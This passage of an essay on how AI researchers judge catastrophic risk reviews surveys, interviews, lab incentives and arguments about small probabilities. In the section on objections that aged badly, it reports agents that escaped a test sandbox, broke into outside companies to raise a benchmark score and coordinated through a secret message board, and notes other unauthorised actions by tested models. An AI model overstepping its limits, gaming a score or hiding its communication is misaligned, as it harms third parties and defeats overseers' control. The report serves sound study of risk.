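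Ranking the two dangers by expected loss would reverse their order, since 5 per cent of eight billion people is 400 million. But people's worries don't follow expected loss closely. In the insurance experiments, raising an uncertain probability a thousandfold hardly changed what people would pay for protection. Misinformation is also already happening, and researchers may have seen it themselves.

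The 3 per cent depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. Separate categories covered superintelligent or sentient AI (2.0 per cent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 per cent) and people losing their agency (1.0 per cent). Adding these to existential risk and to alignment and control gives 12 per cent, more than any single category. This is an upper limit, because one answer could count in up to three categories. Other worries can also be combined, and nearly 25 per cent of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Some of those people may have had a catastrophe in mind, such as a terrorist designing a virus. However we group the answers, only a minority named the loss of control over advanced AI as their main worry.

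Grace and colleagues found much the same when they asked a similar question. They asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. False information such as fake videos came top, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion at 79 per cent. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh, although Grace's respondents gave a 5 per cent chance of something like extinction.

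Karanam, a member of the UCL team, went further than the data allow in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answering the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". Researchers may worry most about something else and still be concerned about an existential threat.

The UCL answers give some support to the idea that researchers worry less about risks they think improbable. About half of respondents agreed that AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, is inevitable. Around 5 per cent of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed. People who don't expect a technology to exist have little reason to fear it. Still, expecting AGI was not enough to make most researchers put its dangers first.

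O'Donovan and colleagues interpret respondents' many worries about misuse as a sign of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists take responsibility for research and leave the uses of technology to society. Nathan and Hyams heard about a similar view in their interviews, that controlling AI is somebody else's job. But two thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects, so many of them don't accept that division when asked directly.

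### Forecasters with a record

AI researchers know the technology, but few have practice at forecasting. In 2022 Karger and colleagues held a tournament that included superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Grace and colleagues report the median chance that each group gave to AI causing human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
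| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The AI experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters'. The groups were small, with 88 superforecasters and 59 experts on AI, nuclear and biological risks combined. The intervals for superforecasters and AI experts also overlap, so the true gap could be much narrower or much wider.

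Neither the superforecasters nor the AI experts are clearly more reliable. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. AI experts understand the systems better, but may overrate AI's power because they chose a career in it. The tournament's questions covered only extinction by 2100, whereas Grace's included permanent disempowerment, so some of the difference between 0.38 and 5 per cent comes from the wording.

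The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent chance of extinction implies an expected loss of about 30 million lives in a population of eight billion. In Jones's model of how much society should spend on AI risk, spending nothing is best when a product that scales with the chance of extinction is below 1. A 1 per cent chance gives a product of 3, and a 0.38 per cent chance gives about 1.1, just enough to justify some spending. The comparison is loose, because Jones's baseline case assumes the danger arrives in ten years, rather than at some point this century. But someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure would need another reason, such as doubt that research can help, to conclude that AI risk deserves no effort.

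### Who answers

Most people who receive a survey ignore it. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors and report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 (5.3 per cent) finished it, and the team analysed answers from 4,260 (4.3 per cent). Grace and colleagues report 15 per cent for 2023. They counted everyone who answered any question and excluded email addresses that didn't work. Both choices raise the rate, but nearly everyone who started their survey finished it, so their rate was still much higher.

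A low response rate matters only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an idea of how large that difference can be. People who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard answered a question adapted from Grace's survey, and their mean answer was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among AI researchers who had answered the original. The wording differed slightly and more than two years had passed, but self-selection probably explains a good part of the gap.

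Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to answer Grace's survey too. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end. Even if the 5 per cent who dropped out had been the least worried, the median answer would still have been 5 per cent. Grace and colleagues also looked up a sample of people who hadn't responded. People in industry and highly cited authors were under-represented in the survey, but those who took part gave similar answers to everyone else, so including more of them would probably have changed little.

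The most persuasive reply is based on respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Fear of extinction is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey, yet their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5 per cent. A motivated minority is therefore unlikely to have produced the headline figure. Other biases are still possible, because 85 per cent of those contacted never answered, and we know their job titles and citation counts but not their opinions.

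O'Donovan and colleagues also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts says money for such surveys has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please its funders. A team's interests seem more likely to affect which questions it asks than how honestly it counts the answers. This also applies to the UCL team, which wants policymakers to spend less time speculating about future risks and more on harms that already concern the public.

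### Whether the numbers are beliefs

The UCL team objects mainly to asking for probabilities at all. They argue that this treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future and hides the researchers' uncertainty and disagreement. Grace and colleagues concede much of this. They describe their respondents as experts in AI, not in forecasting, and report how widely the answers varied.

Small changes in the survey's wording also had large effects on the answers. One group of respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every task better than people, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. Another group forecast when machines would be able to do every job better than people, which is nearly the same thing, and the even-chance date was 2116. If such a change can move a forecast by 69 years, we shouldn't put much weight on the difference between a 5 and a 10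 per cent chance of extinction.

A more specific worry is that people say "5 per cent" when they mean something tiny. The college graduates in Karger's study gave far lower odds once they had seen examples such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning. AI Impacts answers that a researcher who really believed in one chance in a million would round it to 0 or 1 per cent, not to 5. Many respondents also gave 10 per cent or more, and it is hard to see those answers as botched attempts to write a minuscule number. Grace and colleagues add that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9 per cent for extinction or severe disempowerment, against 5 per cent for those who had thought little. (One of their tables shows a much bigger difference on the question about extremely bad outcomes, but it conflicts with another that has both groups at 5 per cent.)

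These replies address rounding well, but are weaker against the possibility that many respondents had no settled belief and chose 5 per cent because it sounds like "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Even people who work on the most advanced systems may use numbers this way. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10 per cent estimate inside an AI laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

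The respondents who had barely thought about the subject are good evidence that the AI Impacts survey didn't attract only worried people. But they gave the same median as the whole group, and some of them couldn't remember having considered the question before. An estimate that someone first makes during a 16-minute survey can't have influenced their choice of career. Only about 10 per cent of respondents said the social effects of such machines had particularly interested them. Many researchers who don't work on catastrophic risk may therefore never have weighed it up, rather than giving it a 5 per cent chance and deciding to do something else. If so, they aren't applying a threshold of concern either, since a person needs some idea of a probability before they can dismiss it as too small.

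AI Impacts defends surveying researchers anyway, because people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and rough guesses are enough to refute that claim.

### Whether sceptics know the arguments

In Grace's 2023 survey, 55 per cent of those asked thought concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for misunderstanding among AI researchers themselves, some of whom haven't come across the main ideas in AI safety. (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded.

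One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. Field's abstract says that only 21 per cent of respondents had heard of it. But in the detailed results, 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The remaining 16 per cent knew a little, so at least 37 per cent had heard of it and the abstract must be wrong.

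Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. Field found a larger difference for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents familiar with it, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But only about 25 respondents were familiar with it, so the 15 per cent is roughly four people.

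About a tenth of the sample worked in AI safety, and most of these people came from a fellowship that Field had also attended. They would know the terms and take the risk seriously even if the two were unrelated among other respondents, and in a sample of 111 they could produce much of the correlation by themselves. Knowing the arguments may also make people worried, but the correlation can't establish this, because people who are already worried seek the arguments out. Field tested whether reading changes opinions by giving respondents one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions barely changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if somebody explained the problem to them.

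Field's survey also found that about 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 42 per cent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19 per cent must have agreed with both. Perhaps they thought a responsible profession ought to be concerned, but felt little concern themselves.

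### Answers from before 2025

The answers in both large surveys predate the AI progress of 2025 and 2026. Grace's latest published data are from October 2023, and the UCL team's are from the summer of 2024. Axios reported in September 2026 that the most advanced systems had made huge gains within a year in working on their own, hacking, and speeding up AI research.

ChatGPT appeared between Grace's 2022 and 2023 surveys. Respondents' forecast for when machines will outdo people at every task moved 13 years earlier, but the median chance they gave of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 per cent.

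AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In July 2025, AlexChalk asked for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts, still used the 2023 survey's figure as the latest from a large survey of experts, so the 2024 results had apparently not appeared by then.

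A smaller, later study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports on 272 experts who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. The threshold for catastrophe was much lower than the one behind Grace's 5 per cent. A loss of more than $100 billion counted, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much. Even if society took practical steps to reduce the risks, the experts put five above 10 per cent, including weapons and cyberattacks, and inequality and unemployment.

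Opinion about the pace of AI may have shifted further. In 2023, 35 per cent of Grace's respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39 per cent said faster progress would. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that by November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so the real change could be smaller than it looks.

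Hsiao (2026) reported in *AI researchers urge international safeguards* that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow development if the risks outpaced human oversight. They could sign without changing jobs or research topics.

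## Why AI researchers say they do not work on catastrophic risk

Surveys record how likely AI researchers think a catastrophe is, but they barely cover why most of those researchers work on something else. Two sets of interviews come closer to explaining this. Both took place before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and some of what people said is now out of date.

### Gates's 97 conversations

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, spoke with 97 machine learning researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Ninety-two had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences the year before, and the other five came through recommendations. The group's median age was about 30, and 38 were doctoral students.

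Gates asked the researchers to imagine an AI system running a company, whose owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. The worry, as in Russell's hospital example, is that a very capable system may not do what people intended. When Gates asked whether this was a sound reason to think such systems dangerous, 57 per cent said yes at some point and 60 per cent said no at some point, so quite a few said both.

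Some of those who disagreed expected engineers to solve the problem in the normal course of building AI, or expected tests to catch any fault before a system was released. Others said that alignment needn't be perfect, or that people have bad goals too. Seventeen were more worried about people misusing AI, and 11 thought humanity faced more dangerous risks. About a fifth thought AGI would never arrive, most often because they couldn't see current progress leading to it.

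Gates also asked some of them whether they were interested in working on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested, though almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. The rest tended to say that it wasn't their problem, since they had other priorities, interests, skills or positions. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems first, and some felt too far from the forefront of the research to be useful. Many interviewees also assumed that governments, leading companies or society in general were already dealing with the problem or eventually would.

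Many of them simply hadn't heard of the field. Three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment. Thirty people accepted Gates's argument although the field was new to them. Not knowing about it is enough to explain why they weren't working on it, without a theory about odds, pay or identity.

### How far to trust the answers

Thirteen of the 55 people who answered, or 24 per cent, were "potentially interested", which is a weak commitment. The share for the whole group is probably lower, because Gates tended to skip the question with people who rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never happen, so as not to frustrate them. If none of the 42 people without an answer would have been interested, the share would be 13 per cent.

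Gates wasn't a neutral interviewer. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates's account of 11 of the conversations, describes emailing researchers out of the blue, paying them to take part and laying out reasons to worry about long-term risks from AI. Gates works on "field-building", which means bringing more people into AI safety, and later founded Arkose, a non-profit that helps machine learning researchers get involved. After an hour with a friendly advocate, researchers may overstate their interest, or may decline politely by saying they lack the right skills when they actually think the concern is nonsense. Another problem with the counts is that one person sorted most of the answers into categories, and nobody checked all of them.

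Gates contacted the researchers again after five to six months, and 95 per cent replied. Fifty-one per cent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. At least 36 per cent therefore reported a change in their beliefs but no new action at work. They may have wanted to please Gates, who had interviewed them, and there was no comparison group to show whether some would have changed their minds anyway. But a wish to please him would presumably have raised both figures, so it doesn't easily explain the gap between them. An hour's conversation also seems to have changed opinions more than the short passages in Field's experiment, which had barely any effect.

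We don't know who was most open to persuasion. According to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates looked for characteristics that might predict this, but called the process messy and gave up on publishing the workings. Finding a difference between students and professors would have helped show how much career incentives matter.

### Curiosity, and worry about other people's fields

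Nathan and Hyams spoke to 15 people, far fewer than Gates did, but their interviewees were more senior, and more than a third were at the top of their field. They found them through their own contacts and through recommendations. About half worked on AI and half on biotechnology, and four fifths were in the United States.

The "engineering mindset" that Nathan and Hyams describe in their interviewees is mostly a love of finding out how things work. One senior AI researcher said that people like him didn't care much about applications, because "we really want to know what thinking is about". Another would prefer a world where he never had to consider policy, which he found boring and distressing. Nathan and Hyams suggest that curiosity grows with feedback, and that scientists get feedback more easily from science than from politics. An experiment works or fails within weeks, whereas a proposal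 for a new regulator may make no progress for years.

However, they were asking about governance, and a researcher who finds policy dull might still enjoy technical work on alignment. Someone curious about thinking could also be curious about why a machine pursues the wrong goal. Several of the 13 people Gates heard from wanted a concrete problem, which fits this view. The engineering mindset may keep people away from catastrophic risk mainly when they see it as a matter for philosophers and politicians.

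The interviewees tended to present themselves as exceptions among indifferent colleagues, and when they did worry about a technology, it was often one from a neighbouring field. A researcher who had watched companies develop rules for selling synthetic DNA was "amazed" that nobody had similar rules for designing new proteins. Nathan and Hyams connect this with David Collingridge's argument that by the time a technology's harms are clear, it may be too entrenched to change. People working on a technology early have the most influence over it, but they were often the least interested in using that influence, while the researchers in neighbouring fields who were interested had none. Worrying about a neighbouring field also requires less sacrifice, since a biologist who thinks AI research should slow down doesn't have to give up any experiments.

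Interviewees also mentioned pay and fashion. One described technically trained people who tried policy work in Washington, then returned to research in California for the salaries. Another said hardly anyone was trying to predict what a piece of DNA does from its sequence alone, which would help DNA suppliers spot dangerous orders. He or she explained that funders prefer "sexier" projects, the work can be very boring, and when a problem stays unsolved for years, papers accumulate saying that it can't be solved. A senior AI researcher said that most people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups working on alignment, were not AI researchers, and that only a small minority in the field took misaligned AI seriously. Both remarks give scientists who care what colleagues think a reason to avoid alignment work, however likely a catastrophe is.

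### One reason standing in for another

Most of these reasons fit one of the three explanations at first sight, but each could also be a cover for another.

| What researchers said | Explanation it seems to support | What else may lie behind it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will never come, or tests will catch any fault | Perceived probability | Reluctance to think badly of one's own work |
| Current systems show no examples | Perceived probability | Incentives, since it is hard to publish an experiment on a system that doesn't exist |
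| Other people are dealing with it | Perceived chance of making a difference | Identity, if the speaker never checked |
| I have other skills and interests | Identity | Incentives, since retraining costs years of output |
| I would need a specific question or an incentive | Incentives | Perceived probability, since a frightened person might go and look for a question |

The claim that enough other people already work on the problem is the easiest to test, because it is about the present. By one later estimate, roughly 400 people worked full-time on catastrophic risk from AI in 2022. Anyone who stayed out because they thought the problem was well staffed should have reconsidered on hearing that number, and those who heard it and did not reconsider probably had another reason.

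Researchers can also avoid responsibility by talking about incentives. Nathan and Hyams noticed that their interviewees explained research culture largely by money, which put the blame outside the scientific community. One successful biologist said he never tried to persuade anyone and only looked for reforms that would also benefit the people who had to follow them. When the interviewer pointed out that something must have convinced him, he laughed and admitted that he understood other people's minds better than his own. If he is typical, researchers may describe their colleagues more accurately than they describe themselves.

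### Objections that have aged badly

When Gates raised the subject of AGI in 2022, the example of recent progress was GPT-3, a language model capable of some translation, coding and mathematics. It was easier then to say that current methods would not lead to AGI. By September 2026 OpenAI was briefing journalists about a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models, as Nolan (2026) mentions in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

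Of the researchers' objections, the lack of examples in current systems has held up least well. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they did it to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. One of the companies was Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents coordinated the attack through a secret message board. The case resembles Gates's imaginary company on a small scale, because the designers wanted to measure the agents' skill, but the agents pursued the score and attacked real businesses,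 which nobody had asked them to do. Models that Anthropic was testing have also taken unauthorised actions in the outside world.

The breach also weakens the objection about testing, because it happened during a test and OpenAI didn't find out for a week. People who trusted testing could reply that OpenAI then paused its training, the kind of correction they had expected. A break-in is also far less serious than a catastrophe, and someone who in 2022 thought extinction very unlikely could still think so.

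Some of the people working on the problem now say they don't have it under control, which makes it harder to believe that others are taking care of it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and wasn't clearly on track to get one. The other objections mostly still stand. For instance, misuse may still be the greater danger, and a few break-ins can't show how good alignment has to be.

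Anyone who sincerely wanted an example in 2022 has had one since July 2026 at the latest. Questioning Gates's interviewees again would be an easy way to find out how many had really been waiting for one.

### What a machine learning career rewards

The companies that build the most advanced AI now pay far more than universities can. In late 2025, a commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000. *The coming AI-driven workplace apocalypse* (2026) quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun, who wrote in the *New York Times* in April 2026 of living among "young researchers earning million-dollar salaries".

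Sun told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that a friend doing a doctorate in AI at Berkeley had seen about half her cohort decide to graduate early and join AI companies, having chosen dissertation topics with those jobs in mind. This is one student's impression of one university. But if the pattern is common, companies are influencing what students research years before hiring them, and students are increasingly writing papers partly to get jobs.

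Sun thinks fear, as well as money, drives the rush to AI companies. Young workers in Silicon Valley joke about a "permanent underclass", the people who will have no economic power once AI does most jobs. Few take the phrase literally, but Sun met many who had sought jobs at AI companies because they feared being left without a share in one. Believing that AI will be enormously powerful can therefore make a researcher keener to build it, since the belief that makes a catastrophe seem possible also makes the shares look more valuable. A simple explanation based on how probable researchers think a catastrophe is would miss this effect.

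These incentives don't all discourage safety work. Companies hire safety researchers too, and Sun considers technical safety work well funded and well respected, partly because it is hard to sell a model that doesn't do what customers want. Safety papers have also become common enough at the main conferences that a student can build a publication record on them. "Doomer", a mocking word for people who fear an AI catastrophe, is the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, though mainly among investors and start-up founders and less so inside the AI companies. Sun worries more about independent policy work and journalism, where pay is lower and colleagues may ridicule anyone who takes extinction seriously. She is a journalist herself, so she knows this work well but also has a personal stake in it.

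Moving to a company can complicate publishing. Before the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025, he and the company agreed that he would need its approval to write about his work there but could otherwise write freely. He had already published a great deal about AI risk and had thought about the terms in advance. A new graduate with no reputation would have less power to negotiate.

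### People who fear the technology and build it

In *Notes on AI, Labor, and China*, Sun (2026) says she also interviewed staff at frontier labs, including friends, acquaintances and strangers, about how they saw the future. The interviews were off the record and lasted about an hour each. For her *Times* essay she spoke to more than 50 technical researchers, economists and policy experts. The people she spoke to were not a random sample. She gives no counts, but says it is "not an uncommon belief" among researchers at these companies that AI has something like a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody.

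She told Qureshi, who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours in June 2026, that she wouldn't build a technology if she believed that about it. When she asked the researchers why they were building it, the most common answer was that AI could cure diseases, make goods cheap and free people from work they dislike, so the risk was worth taking. Many also thought that if their company stopped, its competitors would build it anyway, so they might as well help make it safer and secure their own future. A few influential people didn't much mind whether humans stayed in charge.

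The second answer isn't obviously irrational. A 10 per cent chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 million lives, but a researcher can affect only a tiny part of that. Suppose that by staying she lowers the risk by a millionth of its size. She then saves

0.1 × 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 800

lives in expectation. If her work instead speeds up a dangerous race and raises the risk by a millionth, she costs 800 lives. Giving the catastrophe higher odds makes both numbers bigger without telling her which one applies. She has to judge that for herself, with no feedback and a very large salary on one side of the question.

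In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith explains why he joined Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its models should behave. He took the job even though he gives a double-digit probability to AI destroying humanity's future, thinks Anthropic itself could cause this, and believes a wiser world would not let any company try to build superintelligence yet. He argues that safety research has to happen somewhere, and that a leading company can do useful things nobody else can, such as sharing evidence of danger from its own models. He also says he would feel worse about a world without Anthropic. One reader commented that the post read like a full justification for not taking the job.

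Readers also asked Carlsmith why he was accepting shares in Anthropic, whose AI he would be helping to make safe. He agreed that the conflict of interest was real but decided to take the shares for now, because he could give money away and also cared about his own freedom and family. Another Anthropic employee said that shares hardly affected his decisions, and that friends, a stable high-status job and the pleasure of being an insider probably biased him more. A reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. Both could be right. If the employee is, paying safety staff without shares would remove only the smaller bias.

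Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and he works on preventing it. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that more senior employees are more worried, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. So the people with the most influence over the technology may also be the most afraid of it. A few years earlier, Nathan and Hyams found nearly the opposite, that those closest to a technology seemed the least concerned. However, Marks was describing one industry from the inside and had no survey to support his account.

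Some evidence suggests that the argument about competitors is sincere. Researchers who keep building only because others would should welcome a rule that slows everyone down, while those who mainly want their shares to rise should oppose it. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 AI workers had signed the July 2026 call for a way to slow development. Their support fits the first motive, but signing required little sacrifice, and we know nothing about the motives of colleagues who didn't sign.

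Jacob Coxon is one of the few who left. He resigned in September 2026 after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and said both companies were "gambling with our lives". He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still had shares in OpenAI. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he was leaving the industry. He said his former colleagues could see the hazards clearly and carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Hubinger agrees with Coxon about the danger but stayed to work on alignment. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he probably had less standing and fewer friendships there to lose.

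## AI researchers who took up the risk, and the odds they give

Most specialists in AI risk tend to think a catastrophe is less likely than not, but few call the chance remote. Evan Hubinger, for example, stayed at Anthropic to work on preventing a catastrophe he thinks quite possible. By contrast, the physicists who checked whether a collider could destroy the Earth thought the idea absurd.

### What specialists answer

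In February 2026 the organisers of a small summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine people agreed to publish their answers. The median was 25 per cent, the mean was 34 per cent, and about a quarter answered 50 per cent or more. The lowest answer was 5 per cent, which is the median among AI researchers in general.

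But the two groups answered different questions. The summit's question didn't mention AI, so the answers could include nuclear war and pandemics. People also understood "disempowerment" differently. One attendee put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power, which might not make the future bad.

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent two questions to about 117 people who studied long-term AI risk. Forty-four replied. The median answers were a 20 per cent chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and a 30 per cent chance that it would be drastically worse because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The means were about 30 and 40 per cent.

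These specialists disagreed widely. One answered about 2 per cent to both questions, and another answered 98 and 96 per cent. On the question about AI systems not doing what people wanted, respondents from Bensinger's own institute averaged 80 per cent and those from OpenAI about 21 per cent. Bensinger had expected at least 80 per cent of safety researchers at five leading organisations to put the risk from too little research above 10 per cent, but only 11 of the 19 he could check did so.

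Another team surveyed 75 specialists at around the same time and got lower figures, with a median of 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time and 5 per cent for one within 50 years. Few of these respondents came from Bensinger's institute. They also chose from a list with fourteen options below 10 per cent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Still, some people in the field in 2021 thought the disaster improbable, at least within their own careers.

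### Whether the worry or the work came first

High estimates among specialists could reflect who chooses the work. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 AI researchers put the risk at 2 per cent and 200 put it at 25 per cent. If 1 per cent of the sceptics and 10 per cent of the worried researchers take up safety work, the field gets 8 sceptics and 20 worried researchers. The field's median estimate is then 25 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the whole profession, although nobody has changed their mind.

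Working on AI risk may also raise people's estimates, because specialists spend their days reading about ways things could go wrong, and a high figure makes their work seem more important. But one specialist who discussed Bensinger's results had noticed giving lower odds when talking to people who might find high ones off-putting.

Sceptics may also be missing from the surveys. One critic complained that the summit's organisers invited people partly because they agreed with one another, then gave them essays by prominent members of the group to read before polling them. The critic thought the guests represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about AI risk. The organisers accepted that the guests were a selected group but thought the essays had influenced them less than the critic supposed. In Bensinger's survey, people from his institute made up about 15 per cent of those he contacted and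 19 per cent of the respondents who named an employer, so they were only slightly more likely to respond than others.

Selection must explain part of the gap, because people who think a danger is negligible have little reason to spend a career on it. We can't tell how much it explains, because neither survey covered what respondents believed before they entered the field. It would help to ask applicants to safety fellowships for their odds, then ask them again five years later. The follow-up would have to include applicants who went into other work.

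People who give a risk high odds also don't always want more resources devoted to it. The summit's attendees leaned slightly towards giving fewer resources to work on the risk that a misaligned AI takes over, and strongly towards giving more to work on the risk that a group of people uses AI to seize power. Only 15 per cent chose technical safety research when asked to pick up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. Presumably many thought it important but already better resourced than advocacy or policy.

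### Working on a risk at low odds

Some AI safety specialists reject the field's standard fear of an AI takeover. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. Nora Belrose gave a takeover by AI about a 1 per cent chance. She was more worried that AI would make most people's labour worthless and lock in extreme inequality, which she gave about a 5 per cent chance. Alex Turner thought a takeover possible only if a person asked for one, because language models had turned out to be good at understanding what users mean. He gave the example of North Korea telling a very capable system to kill Americans.

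Belrose gave low odds to one catastrophe and higher odds to another, and Turner disagreed mainly about the cause, so neither fully fits the description of someone working on a danger they think remote. The clearest case is the anonymous respondent who gave Bensinger odds of about 2 per cent and was about 94 per cent sure that people would build AGI.

The usual argument for working on the risk does not need high odds. Bengio (2023), in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, holds that even a small probability deserves attention when the possible harm is so large. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has made the case to people choosing a job, at greatest length in a profile by Hilton, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*. Spelled out, the argument needs these premises:

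- An AI catastrophe would be bad enough that even a small chance of it is a large expected loss.
- Research can make it at least slightly less likely.
- Few people do this research, so one more adds more than they would in a crowded field.
- A small chance of preventing a huge harm counts in proportion to its size.
- The person has nothing better to do with their career.

People usually state the first three premises and assume the last two. Philosophers have mostly attacked the premise about small chances, but the premise about research deserves more attention than it has received.

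### Muggers and very small probabilities

In Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway. He claims magic powers and promises a reward. Suppose Pascal gives this one chance in 10 quadrillion of being true, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The wallet then buys an expected

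10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days,

which is a bargain. If Pascal lowers the probability, the mugger can name a larger reward. Anyone who weighs small chances strictly in proportion, and sets no limit on how good an outcome can be, seems to be at the mercy of whoever makes the wildest promise.

The obvious response is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, which would mean deliberately adopting a threshold of concern. Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that this has a drawback. Suppose you start with a certain benefit and can repeatedly trade away a hundredth of your chance of winning for a vastly better prize. Each trade looks sensible. After 1,375 trades, you have about a one-in-a-million chance of an unimaginably large prize. If every trade was an improvement, this gamble must be better than the certain benefit. To avoid that conclusion, you have to say either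 that at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a tiny drop in the odds, or that a series of improvements need not leave you better off.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, warned of a more practical danger in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011). A rough estimate should move us less than a firm one. Suppose projects of some kind usually save one life per researcher, give or take one, and someone claims that a new project would save 100, give or take 100. If both uncertainties follow bell curves, each figure gets a weight of one divided by its error squared, and the combined estimate is

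(1 × 1 + 0.0001 × 100) ÷ 1.0001 ≈ 1.01 lives.

A firmer claim of three lives, give or take one, would shrink to two. The modest project is the better choice, even though its claimed benefit is 33 times smaller. This assumes that projects rarely differ much from the usual one. If a few are thousands of times better than the rest, a rough estimate of 100 lives deserves more weight. Karnofsky later directed large grants to AI safety, so he evidently didn't think his warning ruled them out.

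David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) questions how large the stakes are. Some advocates count all the people who could live over millions of years if humanity survives this century. But if every century carries the same risk *r*, humanity can expect to get through only

(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

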